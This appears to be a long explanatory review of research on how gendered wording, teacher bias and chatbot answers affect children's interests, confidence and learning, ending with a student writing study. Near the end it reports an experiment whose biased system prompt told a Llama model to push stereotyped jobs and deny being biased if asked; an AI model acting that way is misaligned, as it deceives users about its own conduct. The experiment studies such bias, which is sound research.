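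Girls also expected to fit in less well in the stereotyped activity, and this statistically accounted for much of their lower interest. *The Brilliance–Belonging Model* (Bauer, Poddar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar explanation for the effects of the brilliance stereotype. Expecting to fit in less well may be why six-year-old girls in Bian and colleagues' study were less interested than boys in a game for "really, really smart" children.

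Boys can react the same way. In a supplementary experiment, Master and colleagues found that boys were less interested in an activity after hearing that it interested girls more. A chatbot that tells a boy that most boys don't enjoy novels could plausibly put him off reading.

The effect is probably smaller in ordinary life than in these experiments. The girls heard the two descriptions together, and the researcher repeated them when asking which folder to take home. A child who reads one chatbot answer has no neutral version to compare it with. The activities were also unfamiliar, and the same description would presumably have less influence on a girl who has enjoyed coding for a year.

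Claims about interest deserve particular attention. Master and colleagues suggest that people may feel freer to say that girls are less interested in a subject than that they are worse at it. In their survey of 1,544 American pupils, 63% thought girls were less interested than boys in engineering, and 51% thought so about computer science. Beliefs about interest predicted girls' own interest better than beliefs about ability did.

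A chatbot could easily write, "Girls tend to be less interested in coding, but don't let that put you off!" This encouragement contains almost exactly the claim that reduced girls' interest in the experiments. LLYC found longer, more cautious answers for young women interested in STEM, which makes such sentences more plausible, though LLYC didn't count them.

### "Boys are good at this game"

Praise for a whole group can also backfire. In *Who is good at this game?*, Cimpian, Mu and Erickson (2012) tested how children are affected by hearing that a group is good at an unfamiliar and difficult task. In the main experiment, 144 children aged four to seven looked at pictures of three-dimensional blocks from different angles, according to New America's *How Messages about Gender and Ability May Affect Young Children*.

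Children did worse after hearing a statement such as "Boys are good at this game". According to the Illinois News Bureau, this happened whether or not the child belonged to the group mentioned, so even boys did worse after hearing that boys were good at the game. The Learning Scientists' *Language about ability, mindset, and motivation and performance* (2017), by someone who worked on the research, contrasts such statements with ones about a single child. Saying that one boy is good at a game doesn't imply that success depends on being a boy.

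Cimpian and colleagues suggest that praise for a group makes success sound like a matter of inborn talent, so a child who then finds the task hard may see little point in trying. This explanation draws on research into "mindsets", or beliefs about whether ability can change, and later evidence has weakened some of that field's claims. A meta-analysis by Sisk, Burgoyne and colleagues (2018) found only a weak relationship between mindset and school achievement. The experiment's finding about children's immediate reaction to a hard puzzle could still be correct, but it gives little reason to expect lasting damage from one sentence.

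Praise for one group may also lower children's opinion of the other. Child & Family Blog's *How children learn common stereotypes from what adults say and don't* (2019) reports that young children who hear "Girls are good at playing basketball" tend to infer that boys are not so good at it, especially if they think the speaker is knowledgeable. If a chatbot told a girl, "Girls are often great readers, so you'll do well!", a brother who saw the message could reasonably infer that boys like him are not so good at reading.

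Reversing the stereotype may not solve the problem. In *Generic References To Gender Predict Essentialism And Stereotyping*, Benitez, Foster-Hanson and Rhodes (2026) recorded 192 parents talking about gender with their three- to five-year-old children. Children whose parents made more general statements about girls and boys held stronger stereotypes, even when the statements were neutral or contradicted a stereotype. This is only a correlation, and parents who often generalise about gender may differ in other ways, but it fits the experiments. The researchers suggest talking about a particular girl who is great at football instead of saying that girls are good at it too.

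### "Doing science" and "being a scientist"

Some wording affects children without mentioning gender. *Subtle Linguistic Cues Increase Girls' Engagement in Science* (Rhodes, Leslie and colleagues, 2019) reports four studies with 501 children in total. Wang, Cardarelli and colleagues describe the basic procedure with four- and five-year-olds in *How Children's Media and Teachers Communicate Exclusive and Essentialist Views of Science*. Some children heard "Today we are going to be scientists", while others heard "Today we are going to do science". They all then played a science game for as long as they liked, which the researchers had rigged so that some attempts would fail.

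Girls gave up sooner if they had heard about "being scientists" than if they had heard about "doing science". This is probably because "scientist" sounds like a special kind of person, and a girl who has already picked up the idea that scientists are men may take a setback as a sign that she isn't one. She is probably less likely to read a setback that way when science is described as something anyone can try.

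The following studies are the best evidence that effects of wording can last beyond a single session. In a field experiment summarised by Wang and colleagues, Rhodes and colleagues randomly assigned 130 pre-school teachers to watch a video with examples of "doing science" language or a control video. Teachers who saw the examples talked less about "scientists" in a later lesson, and children who heard less talk about "scientists" were more interested in science several days afterwards. *Maladaptive but malleable* reports one cross-sectional and two longitudinal studies with 872 children aged four and five. It concludes that talk of being a scientist contributes to gender stereotypes about science, especially among girls, and that different wording can durably disrupt them. Overlapping teams ran these studies, so a test by independent researchers would be valuable.

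In the same line of research, Wang and colleagues describe a study by Lei and colleagues of primary-school pupils from ethnic groups that are under-represented in science. Over a school year, the pupils became less interested in being scientists and less confident that they could be, but stayed interested in doing science and confident that they could do it. Their confidence that they could be scientists is close to ability self-concept. However, the study concerned ethnicity as well as gender, and what a child thinks she could become is not quite the same as how good she thinks she is now.

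A chatbot that writes "Great question, young scientist!" is referring to scientists rather than science, as children's television often does. Wang and colleagues found 371 references to science in 10 American children's television series, and 56% of them were about scientists. Such phrases may add little to what children already hear, even if chatbots use them often.

### "Girls are as good as boys"

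A child who asks a chatbot whether boys are better at maths will probably get a reassuring answer, such as "No, girls are just as good as boys at maths!" Chestnut and Markman (2018), in *Girls Are as Good as Boys at Math*, argue that this sentence can imply that boys are better. People normally compare the less typical thing with the more typical one, which is why "zebras are like horses" sounds more natural than "horses are like zebras". "Girls are as good as boys" therefore makes boys the standard by which girls are judged.

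They tested this on 640 American adults. Most read a short summary of a real study that had found equal maths scores among about seven million pupils. The summaries differed only in how they worded the comparison. Everyone then said either which gender is naturally more skilled at maths or which has to work harder to be good at it. They had to choose one gender, so an even split is the closest the results can come to showing a belief in equality.

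| Wording of the summary | Share crediting boys with more natural ability |
|---|---|
| No summary | 67% |
| Girls do as well as boys | 71% |
| Boys do as well as girls | 32% |
| Girls and boys do equally well | 52% |
| Boys and girls do equally well | 53% |

The usual "as good as" wording did not weaken the stereotype, even though the summary reported solid evidence against it. Saying that girls and boys do equally well brought the answers close to an even split, whichever gender was named first. In another experiment, people who were asked directly said that "as good as" sentences were not biased, so they seem not to notice that the wording implies one gender is better.

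In *Just as good* (2021), Chestnut, Zhang and Markman studied 337 children aged 7 to 11. According to Young (2021), in *Saying that girls are "just as good" as boys at maths*, puppets told the children how well boys and girls on another planet could whistle, hop, do handstands or snap their fingers. When the puppets said that one gender was "just as good" as the other, children tended to think that the gender named last was naturally better. They showed no such preference when the puppets said that boys and girls were equally good.

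This is the best replicated of the wording effects. Qian, Goldin-Meadow and Bian (2025), in *Gesture counteracts gender stereotypes conveyed through subtle linguistic cues*, found it again in children aged 8 to 11, using invented activities such as "yuzzing". In their first study, the children who saw a speaker with her hands at rest credited the gender at the end of the sentence with more natural ability in 61% of trials. If answers that the wording didn't influence were evenly split, then the wording determined about 22% of answers:

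0.50 + (0.22 ÷ 2) = 0.61

When the speaker held both palms at the same height, the figure was 45%, which is not reliably different from an even split. A text chatbot can't make this gesture, but it can write "equally good".

In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the maths test with 597 adults and found that people can resist the implication. About 71% said an "as good as" sentence was the part of the summary that most influenced their answer. Among these people, 51% credited boys with more ability after reading "girls do as well as boys", compared with 29% after reading the reverse. Among the rest, the figures were 77% and 35%. It is less clear whether children who pay attention to the wording can discount it in the same way.

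The children in these experiments judged boys and girls on other planets, so the results show that wording can teach a belief about groups, but not that children apply the belief to themselves. Evidence of such internalisation would be a girl rating her own maths ability lower after reading "girls are as good as boys".

### The gender gap in self-esteem

Boys and men report higher self-esteem than girls and women on average, but the difference is small. Kling, Hyde and colleagues (1999), in *Gender Differences in Self-Esteem*, combined results from 97,121 people and found a gap of 0.21 standard deviations. If you picked one male and one female at random, the male would have the higher score about 56% of the time. The gap was largest in late adolescence, at 0.33 standard deviations, where the male would have the higher score about 59% of the time.

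Stereotypes may contribute to the gender gap in self-esteem, but differences between countries don't fit a simple version of that explanation. Bleidorn and colleagues (2016) analysed online questionnaires from nearly a million people aged 16 to 45 in 48 countries. Males had higher self-esteem on average, but the gap tended to be larger in richer countries with more gender equality. If unequal treatment were the main cause, we would expect the gap to be smaller in those countries. Women there may compare themselves with men more often, or people in different countries may interpret the questions differently. A survey at one point in time can't distinguish between these possibilities.

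The gender gap in self-esteem also varies by area of life. In a meta-analysis of 115 studies, Gentile and colleagues (2009) found that males rated themselves higher on appearance (by 0.35 standard deviations) and athletic ability (0.41), while females rated themselves higher on behaviour and morality. There was no reliable gap in how they rated their overall academic ability, but opposite differences in subjects such as maths and reading can cancel out in that average.

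If chatbots affect girls' self-esteem, answers about looks and weight seem a more likely cause than lists of careers. A girl may find it harder to dismiss the idea that her body is wrong than the idea that engineering isn't for her. Rooein and colleagues found an emphasis on appearance in stories for daughters, and Plan International found different weight advice for girls and boys. These findings are a small part of the research, but they may matter more for self-esteem than that suggests.

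### Pressure to conform

Stereotypes can also hurt children who don't fit them. In *Gender Identity*, Egan and Perry (2001) surveyed 182 American pupils in grades 4 to 8, roughly ages 9 to 14. They asked the pupils how typical of their gender they felt and how much pressure to conform they felt from parents, friends and themselves. Pupils who felt more pressure tended to have lower self-esteem.

Pupils who felt typical of their gender tended to have higher self-esteem. A stereotyped answer might therefore reassure a girl who loves ballet but make a girl who loves wrestling feel odd. If a study averaged their self-esteem scores, these effects could cancel out, and researchers might conclude that the answer had no effect. A good study of chatbots would need to ask children how typical of their gender they feel before showing them the answers.

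Here too, it is uncertain which causes which. Pressure may lower self-esteem, but an unhappy child may also feel pressure more easily. Teasing by other children could cause both the pressure and the low self-esteem. A chatbot that tells a boy "most boys your age prefer action stories" adds a little to the pressure he already feels, but probably far less than a classmate who laughs at his book.

### Dolls, princesses and body image

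Some experiments have found that stereotyped media affect girls' body image immediately. Dittmar, Halliwell and Ive (2006), in *Does Barbie Make Girls Want to Be Thin?*, showed 162 girls aged five to eight pictures of Barbie, pictures of a larger doll called Emme, or pictures without dolls. Girls who saw Barbie were less satisfied with their bodies and more often wanted to be thinner, but the oldest girls showed no such immediate effect.

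Hayes and Tantleff-Dunn (2010), in *Am I Too Fat to Be a Princess?*, got a different result with 121 girls aged three to six. Watching clips from animated films that emphasised appearance didn't make the girls less satisfied with their bodies, though nearly half of them already worried about being fat. The two experiments used different pictures, ages and measures, and together they suggest that any immediate effect depends a good deal on such details.

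The best-known long-term study, *Pretty as a Princess* (Coyne and colleagues, 2016), followed 198 children for a year from about the age of five. Those who were more involved with Disney princess films and toys behaved in more stereotypically feminine ways a year later, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier behaviour. But the researchers found no sign that princesses had lowered girls' body esteem. Girls who began with lower body esteem became more involved with princesses over the year, so a survey at a single time could have made princesses look like the cause of low body esteem.

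Coyne and colleagues' later study, *Princess Power* (2021), followed 307 children from pre-school to about age 10. Contrary to expectations, those who had been more involved with princesses when they were small were later less attached to rigid norms of masculinity, such as the idea that boys should hide their feelings. The researchers also didn't find the lasting damage to body image that many critics of princess play feared.

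Princess play may not have caused the more flexible attitudes, because parents who are happy for a son to dress as Elsa probably also teach him different things about gender than other parents do. But a princess film may spend a lot of time on dresses and also show a girl making the important decisions, so counting its stereotyped features is a poor way to predict its effect.

Reversing stereotypes in children's media has mixed results too. In *Peer Toy Play as a Gateway to Children's Gender Flexibility*, about 80 children saw magazine pages of other children playing with either stereotyped or counter-stereotyped toys. The counter-stereotyped pages didn't reduce overall support for excluding children from play because of their gender. Boys supported exclusion more than girls did after seeing the stereotyped pages, but there was no reliable difference after the counter-stereotyped pages. The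 sample was small, so this result needs to be replicated.

### What children say about themselves

Plan International UK, a branch of the charity that tested ChatGPT's advice, published a survey of British children in *TikTok's drip-feed of misogyny forces boys and girls into separate online worlds* (2026). The survey covered a representative sample of 1,440 children aged 7 to 17 in February and March 2026. About 70% of girls and 67% of boys said they regularly saw messages online about how they should look, behave or dress, or which careers and interests they should pursue. About 32% of girls and 23% of boys said online content had stopped them from acting, dressing or behaving as they wanted.

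With samples of this size, the nine-point difference between girls and boys is almost four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The figures also show that many boys feel restricted. But a child who says that a video stopped her from wearing something can't know what she would have done without it. She may be right, or she may be attributing to a recent video an attitude she got from her friends.

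Self-reports can also miss real effects. Chestnut and Markman's participants changed their answers according to the wording, yet said the wording was unbiased. A child influenced in this way would honestly report no effect in a survey. The reported rate of 32% could therefore be too high or too low, and it is unclear from the survey which.

The survey also provides little evidence about chatbots. It covered online content in general, combined advice about clothes with advice about careers, and didn't measure self-esteem. Plan International UK used the results to campaign for stricter regulation of social media, which isn't a reason to dismiss them. But answers about social media feeds can't substitute for answers about homework help from chatbots.

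### Why effects on interest are easier to establish

Interest in a new activity is among the easiest things for a message to change. A girl has no opinion of the triangle folder before the researcher describes it, and she rates it a minute later. Her self-esteem reflects years of experience with family, friends, school and her own body, so one sentence is less likely to change it.

The effects on self-esteem are also likely to be so small that only very large studies could find them. For an experiment that compares two separate groups, a common rule gives the number of children needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect:

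children per group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

Researchers need about 34 children per group to detect an effect of 0.69 standard deviations, like the one in Master and colleagues' second experiment. If a year of stereotyped answers lowered girls' self-esteem by 0.1 standard deviations, or about half of the overall gender gap, they would need 1,600 girls per group. An effect of 0.02 would require 40,000. A small study that found no change in self-esteem would therefore be weak evidence that stereotyped answers have no effect on it. The two smaller effects are only illustrations, and the harm could exceed the gender gap, since stereotypes could lower the self-esteem of both girls and boys.

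Ethics also limits the research. Master and colleagues could tell children something false about a folder because they explained the truth soon afterwards. No responsible researcher would spend a year telling girls that they are bad at maths. It would be acceptable, however, to randomly give some schools a chatbot with fewer stereotyped answers and leave others with the one they already use. Researchers could then measure interest, confidence in each subject and self-esteem separately at the end of the year. They would probably see any change in interest first.

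## Whether stereotypes at school change learning and subject choice

Human teachers are the closest precedent for a biased AI tutor. They explain, correct and encourage, often with the same pupils for years. Economists have followed thousands of pupils, and a teacher's gender bias appears to change what they learn, though the effect on test scores is usually small. There is much weaker evidence for the better-known idea that merely reminding girls of a stereotype lowers their scores.

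### Separating a teacher's bias from everything else

Comparing the pupils of more and less biased teachers isn't enough to show that the bias affects learning. If biased teachers tended to work in poorer districts, their pupils would score lower whatever the teachers believed. Assigning pupils to teachers by lottery would solve this, because the groups would be alike on average at the start. Some school systems come close to a lottery, though not by design, and researchers call this quasi-random assignment.

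Carlana's *Implicit Stereotypes* (2019) is a study of Italian middle schools, where pupils keep the same classmates for three years. Principals try to make the classes alike in gender balance, ability and family background, then give each class a maths teacher. Carlana found no more of a link than chance would produce between how strongly maths teachers held stereotypes and their pupils' gender, immigrant background or parents' education and jobs.

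The next step is to compare girls with boys in the same class:

effect = (girls' average − boys' average, more biased teacher) − (girls' average − boys' average, less biased teacher)

A teacher who explains fractions badly lowers the average scores of both girls and boys, so generally bad teaching doesn't affect the gap between them. In Carlana's data, girls scored about 0.20 standard deviations below boys when the teacher associated maths with boys, and about 0.15 below when the teacher associated it with girls. The effect of the teacher's stereotype is therefore to widen the gap by about 0.05 standard deviations.

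Only the pupils were assigned quasi-randomly, so teachers with strong stereotypes may differ from other teachers in further ways that affect girls. In Carlana's sample, they were more often men and more often from southern Italy. Accounting for these and many other characteristics hardly changed the result, but an unmeasured trait, such as a preference for competitive lessons, could still explain part of it.

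### Two ways to measure bias

Carlana gave about 1,400 maths and literature teachers an Implicit Association Test, the kind of reaction-time test the Singapore team used for brilliance. Teachers sorted male and female names together with scientific and humanities subjects. Asking them directly would have revealed little, since 85% of the maths teachers said there was no innate gender difference in maths ability, and their answers had no clear relationship to their reaction times.

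Other economists have used marks. Lavy and Sand (2018), in *On the Origins of Gender Gaps in Human Capital*, compared marks from teachers, who knew their pupils, with marks from outside examiners, who saw no names:

bias towards boys = (boys' teacher mark − boys' anonymous mark) − (girls' teacher mark − girls' anonymous mark)

They studied 3,011 pupils in Tel Aviv, where the law forbids primary schools to sort pupils into classes by ability or background. Of 296 statistical tests for sorting, 18 were positive, while chance alone would produce about 15. Terrier's *Boys Lag Behind* (2016) used a similar method with 4,490 pupils at 35 French middle schools, mostly in deprived areas.

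Marks reflect what teachers do, but they are harder to interpret. In Tel Aviv, pupils sat the anonymous exam about a year before the one their teachers marked, so a teacher would look biased towards boys if the boys in the class really improved during that year. Lavy and Sand found that a teacher who taught a class both maths and Hebrew tended to show a similar bias in both (a correlation of 0.49). When different people taught the two subjects, the correlation was 0.21 and could have been due to chance. This suggests the measure reflects something about the teacher, though it may partly be a teaching style that suits boys rather than unfair marking.

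Measures of teachers' gender stereotypes and of bias in their marking seem to overlap. According to *The Impact of Teacher Gender Bias on High School Student Outcomes*, maths teachers who strongly associate science with males also mark boys more generously than anonymous examiners do.

### Effects on scores, confidence and courses

The table shows the estimated effect of having a teacher whose bias is one standard deviation stronger. Terrier's figures come from the 2020 published version, as quoted in Stewart-Williams's *Boys are falling behind*.

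| Study | Direction of bias | Maths scores | Course choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlana, Italy | Associating maths with boys | Girls fall 0.03 standard deviations further behind boys | Girls 1.9 points more likely to choose vocational school, relative to boys |
| Lavy and Sand, Israel | Marking in favour of boys | Boys gain 0.07 to 0.11; girls lose up to 0.06 | Boys take more advanced maths, girls less |
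| Terrier, France | Marking in favour of girls | Boys progress 0.12 less than girls | Girls 3.6 points more likely to choose a science track, relative to boys |

These effects are modest. A loss of 0.05 standard deviations would move a girl from the middle of the national ranking to about the 48th percentile. But Carlana's estimate is probably too low, because teachers who take the reaction-time test twice often get rather different scores, and this noise makes the measured effect smaller than the real one. A correction that Carlana cites from a study of managers would nearly double the estimate.

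The effect also varied among girls. Among pupils who were in the bottom third early in middle school, girls with a more biased teacher fell behind boys by a further 0.095 standard deviations. There was no reliable effect in the top third. A girl who is already struggling may take a teacher's low opinion as confirmation, because she has less evidence against it than a girl who does well in maths.

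Carlana's results on confidence are especially relevant to chatbots because they concern ability self-concept. About 800 pupils rated themselves as good, mediocre or bad at each subject. When the maths teacher was one standard deviation more biased, the gap between the shares of girls and boys who rated themselves bad at maths was 4.8 percentage points wider, and differences in test scores explained little of this. However, the estimate is only two standard errors from zero, and an analysis that used all three ratings gave a less certain result. Confidence in other subjects didn't clearly change, and Carlana didn't measure self-esteem.

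The shift towards vocational school is also less certain than the table suggests. It came mainly from girls with low or missing test scores, and it was smaller and statistically unclear among pupils who had taken the test. The choice matters in Italy because under 2% of vocational pupils go on to university, compared with about 74% of pupils from academic schools. In Israel, advanced maths and science courses are the way into engineering degrees, so even a small influence at primary school could close off careers. In Lavy and Sand's sample, 24% of boys and 13% of girls completed the highest level of maths.

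Bias doesn't always favour boys. Terrier found that French maths teachers on average marked girls 0.3 standard deviations more generously than anonymous examiners did, with no such difference in literacy. In the 2016 version of the paper, girls made more progress with a maths teacher who favoured them, and boys made no less progress. But literacy teachers who marked boys harshly slowed their progress. Carlana found no effect of literature teachers' stereotypes on girls' or boys' reading, so it is unclear whether boys are as vulnerable in reading as girls are in maths.

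Terrier's maths result gives some reason to think that the warmer comments chatbots write to girls could help them. Teachers' generous marks may have persuaded some girls that they could do science, and Terrier estimates that without those marks the gender gap in choosing a science track would have been about 12% larger. But a mark is a much stronger signal than a chatbot's warm tone, and it comes from a teacher, whose judgement matters to pupils.

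Such estimates should be treated cautiously. In the 2016 version of the paper, Terrier attributed 21% of boys' falling behind in maths to biased marking. This headline figure dropped to 6% in the published version, although the estimated effect of a biased teacher had barely changed. The phrase "falling behind" could also mislead. IPP's *A helping hand for girls*, a policy brief on the same school district, reports that girls started middle school behind boys in maths and then caught up.

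*The Short and the Long Run Impact of Gender Biased Teachers*, a study of Greek secondary schools, supports the general pattern. Lavy and Megalokonomou observed the same teachers with several classes, which makes it easier to tell a teacher's habits from the quirks of one class. Girls whose maths teacher had favoured boys in grade 11 did worse in maths the following year, while boys did better.

### Stereotype threat

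Stereotype threat is the hypothesis that being reminded of a negative stereotype about one's group lowers performance on a test. In the best-known experiments on maths, Spencer, Steele and Quinn (1999) gave students a difficult test, telling some that it showed gender differences and others that it didn't. Women did worse than men only in the first group. FORRT's *Stereotype Threat*, a teaching guide, notes that the women who expected gender differences were also more anxious. The proposed explanation was that worry about confirming the stereotype uses up attention needed for the problems.

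If stereotype threat had a strong and general effect, one careless sentence from a chatbot before an exam could lower a girl's marks. For some years, the evidence seemed to support such an effect. Flore and Wicherts, in *Does stereotype threat influence performance of girls in stereotyped domains?* (2015), combined 47 comparisons of schoolgirls and found that stereotype threat lowered scores by 0.22 standard deviations on average.

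They also found several signs of publication bias, which arises when journals publish positive results and researchers leave the others unpublished. A 2005 experiment by Johns, Schmader and Martens illustrates how this inflates an average. Its estimated effect for 45 women was −0.82, with a margin of error of about 0.63. A study that small can reach statistical significance only if its estimate is more than about 0.63 from zero in either direction. If the true effect were −0.2, every significant result from such a study would overstate its size at least threefold, and a meta-analysis of published studies would overstate it too.

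After Flore and Wicherts called for a large study to settle the matter, Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2018) tested 2,064 Dutch high school pupils in a registered report, which means that the journal reviewed the plan before anyone knew the results. They found no effect on girls' maths scores, even among the girls the theory identifies as most vulnerable, such as those who cared most about maths, were most anxious about it or faced the hardest questions.

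The newest multi-site test repeated the 2005 experiment. *Registered Replication Report* combines eight replications with 1,502 participants, 822 of them women. Women scored lower than men overall, but the reminder made no difference:

| Test of the same procedure | Women | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2005 | 45 | −0.82 | −1.45 to −0.18 |
| Eight replications | 822 | −0.006 | −0.15 to 0.14 |

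The new interval excludes both the original estimate and the much smaller average of −0.22 from the studies of schoolgirls. The largest meta-analysis as of 2019, which covered several stereotyped groups, had already concluded that the effects "range from negligible to small" (reported in Dolan, 2019, *Largest meta-analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat*).

The best tests have therefore not supported stereotype threat as a general explanation of girls' maths scores, though it may still have small effects in particular settings. Murphy argues in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated* that the effect depends on time and place, and that stereotypes about women's maths ability have weakened since the early experiments. This is plausible, since Miller and colleagues found that children now barely favour boys in maths. But if the effect has faded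 because the stereotype has, stereotype threat is no longer a good reason to worry about maths. Defenders of the theory would do better to test it in computing or engineering, where children's stereotypes are still fairly strong, and to say in advance which settings should produce an effect.

The findings of the teacher studies don't depend on whether stereotype threat is real. Carlana interprets the Italian results partly as stereotype threat, but a girl who spends three years with a teacher who expects little of her may also get easier questions, less help and less practice. Given the failed replications of stereotype threat, these explanations are now more likely than anxiety during the exam.

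### Whether expectations cause results or predict them

The dispute over teachers' expectations goes back to *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), by Rosenthal and Jacobson. They told teachers at a Californian primary school that certain pupils were about to make rapid intellectual progress, but had picked the names at random. A year later, those pupils had gained about four IQ points more than their classmates, mainly because of large gains in the two youngest grades. The experiment became famous as proof that teachers' expectations are self-fulfilling, but critics attacked its IQ tests almost immediately.

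Jussim and Harber (2005) reviewed 35 years of research in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*. They concluded that teachers' expectations can be self-fulfilling, but that this effect is typically small and expectations predict achievement mostly because they are accurate. For example, a teacher who expects a pupil to fail algebra has usually seen the pupil's work in the subject. They left open whether the effect is stronger for pupils from stigmatised groups.

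Carlana's design avoids much of this problem. A teacher's reaction times to "Anna" and "calculus" contain no information about any particular girl in the class, so a link between them and her results can't come from the teacher's accurate knowledge of her. Marks are more vulnerable, because a teacher who marks a boy above his exam score may know that he had a bad day. Lavy and Sand therefore recalculated the teacher's bias for each pupil, leaving that pupil out. Across all three subjects, the effect on boys fell from 0.092 to 0.052 standard deviations, and the effect on girls became indistinguishable from zero. Some of the original estimate may have reflected accurate knowledge, though leaving out a pupil also makes the measure noisier. Lavy and Sand treat the original and recalculated estimates as upper and lower bounds.

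A stereotype can also contain some truth about averages. In Italy, boys are about 1.5 times as likely as girls to be in the top tenth in maths. But as with essays, once a teacher has seen a pupil's work, knowing the pupil's gender adds almost nothing to the teacher's estimate of their ability.

### Whether small effects add up

Small effects would matter much more if they accumulated over a childhood. Suppose that each year of biased teaching widens a gap by *e*, and that a share *r* of any existing gap carries over to the next year:

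gap after n years = e × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

An effect of 0.03 standard deviations a year would produce a gap of 0.27 after nine years if it carried over in full, but only 0.06 if half of the accumulated effect faded each year. A one-year study can't show which would happen, because the annual effect is the same in both cases.

The evidence is mixed on whether the effects of teachers' bias and expectations last. In Tel Aviv, the effect of a primary teacher's bias on boys was nearly as large in the exams at the end of high school (0.091 standard deviations) as in grade 8 (0.094). Jussim and Harber, however, judged expectation effects more likely to fade than to accumulate.

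An effect can also last without growing. Terrier found that a second year with the same biased teacher didn't set boys back any further. Carlana's results suggest that the effect may grow. She found no detectable effect after a year or less, but a gap of 0.037 after three years with the same teacher, compared with 0.006 in classes that had changed teachers. But the difference between those two figures could be due to chance. These studies establish only that some effects persist for years, not that each year of bias adds as much as the one before.

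Scimex's *A maths performance gap is forming between boys and girls* describes an analysis by Martinot and colleagues of 2.65 million children in French schools. Girls and boys started school at about the same level in maths. Boys were ahead after four months, and their lead had quadrupled by the start of the second year. The timing suggests that something about school contributes to the gap, which could be teachers, classmates, the style of the tests or girls' anxiety about maths. Parents may also start to treat maths differently once lessons begin.

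### From a teacher to a chatbot

The Italian pupils spent at least six hours a week with their maths teacher, or roughly 600 hours over three years. A girl who asked a chatbot about maths for one hour each school week would take about 18 years to reach 600 hours. An hour with a teacher isn't equivalent to an hour with a chatbot, because a teacher divides attention among some 20 pupils while a chatbot answers one, but the difference in exposure is still very large.

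Teachers also have authority that a homework chatbot lacks. They give marks, and in Italy they send each family an official letter recommending a type of high school. Girls were about 10 percentage points more likely than boys to follow a recommendation to attend vocational school. A chatbot's list of careers is not official, but that would change if schools used AI to mark work or advise on courses.

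A chatbot may, however, depend more on labels than a teacher does. Raudenbush (1984) combined 18 experiments in the style of Rosenthal and Jacobson, and found that false information about pupils had little effect on their IQ scores if the teachers had already known them for more than about two weeks. Teachers seem to rely on what they have been told until they have seen enough for themselves. A chatbot without memory cannot build up this knowledge from one conversation to the next, so it may have only a pupil's current essay, name and gender to go on. But chatbots often have no gender cue at all, whereas teachers always do.

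Human feedback is gendered too. IPP's *Equal performance, equal marks* analyses more than 600,000 reports on French science pupils in their last year of school and finds that teachers described girls and boys of similar attainment in different words. The vocabulary of maths reports alone predicted a pupil's gender correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A fair test of chatbot comments would compare them with real teachers' comments like these rather than with those of an ideal teacher.

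The most important difference between chatbots and teachers is probably that a chatbot's bias is more uniform. In Tel Aviv, some teachers favoured boys and others girls, even within one school, so a child who changes teachers gets a mixture. If the biases of nine successive teachers were independent and centred on zero, and their effects fully added up, the typical total would be only three times the effect of one teacher (the square root of nine). Nine years with a chatbot that was always biased in the same direction would produce nine times the effect. But teachers as a group may also be biased in one direction, and companies often replace their models, sometimes with ones that have different biases.

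A tiny effect can also change many children's choices if a chatbot is widely used. If a chatbot had a tenth of the effect on vocational choices that Carlana estimated for teachers, it would change the choice of about two girls in every 1,000. No school would notice that, but among a million girls it would be about 1,900. The tenth is only an illustration, and the true figure could well be zero.

A chatbot could also make up for a biased teacher. The Italian girls most harmed by biased teachers were already weak in maths, and they have the most to gain from a patient tutor that sets them the same problems as boys and corrects the same mistakes. But GPT-5 mini appears to pass over girls' mistakes in physics, which gives schools a reason to check that a chatbot sets and corrects work the same way for girls and boys before relying on it.

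## Whether chatbots pass stereotypes on to the people who use them

A chatbot's stereotype can get into a user's writing without changing what the user believes. A student who copies a chatbot's sentences into an essay spreads any stereotypes they imply, but may not agree with the sentences or remember them the next day. Researchers have more direct evidence of transfer into writing than into belief. Nearly all of this evidence comes from adults, while the research on children mostly involves robots.

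### Career plans written with a biased model

Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, asked 123 undergraduates to write a career plan of at least 200 words for a fictional recent graduate. The study used four profiles, each in a male and a female version that differed only in name and pronouns. Every profile included two experiences that suggest agency and two that suggest communion. For example, one graduate had won a regional hackathon and run a pitch competition, and had also helped rural women practise English and held weekly check-ins for students during exams.

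The students worked in a lab where they couldn't open other AI tools. Each received one profile at random and wrote with no AI, with a neutral model or with a biased one. Both models were Llama 3.3, with different system prompts. The neutral prompt told the model to rely on the person's experience, skills and interests and not to suggest stereotypical jobs. The biased prompt described men as "naturally driven, ambitious, and suited to leadership" and women as "naturally warm, supportive". It also told the model to suggest stereotyped jobs and to deny being biased if asked.

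A classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, then labelled every sentence in the plans as agentic or communal. From these labels, the researchers calculated:

agency score = agentic sentences ÷ all sentences

gap = average score of plans about men − average score of plans about women

The classifier labelled about 92% of its test sentences correctly. Its only labels were agency and communion, so it had to assign one of them even to sentences that expressed neither.

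| Condition | Agency score, men | Agency score, women | Gap | 95% interval for the gap | Job matches gender stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 | 0.013 to 0.227 | 45% |
| Neutral model | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 | −0.054 to 0.122 | 39% |
| Biased model | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 | 0.150 to 0.330 | 71% |

In a ten-sentence plan, students who used the biased model wrote roughly seven agentic sentences for a man and five for a woman. The gap was larger than in the other two conditions because scores for women were clearly lower with the biased model, while scores for men didn't differ reliably between the three conditions. Hossain and colleagues give an example in which the plan for a man emphasises his agentic experiences, while the plan for a woman with the same history leaves them out. Someone who looked only for exaggerated praise of men would miss this bias.

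The gap was larger with the biased model than with the neutral model by more than three standard errors, so that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison with no AI is less certain, because students who wrote alone also described men as more agentic. The gap with the biased model was 0.125 larger than theirs, which is only about 1.7 standard errors. The gap was smaller with the neutral model than without AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

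### Which jobs the students recommended

Hossain and colleagues counted a job as stereotyped if one gender makes up more than 60% of its workers in the United States. With the biased model, 30 of 42 students recommended a job that matched the stereotype for the graduate's gender, compared with 18 of 40 students without AI. Again, the change mainly affected women. About 70% of the women got a female-dominated job with the biased model, compared with 15% with the neutral one. Among the men, 74% got a male-dominated job with the biased model, compared with 62% with the neutral one.

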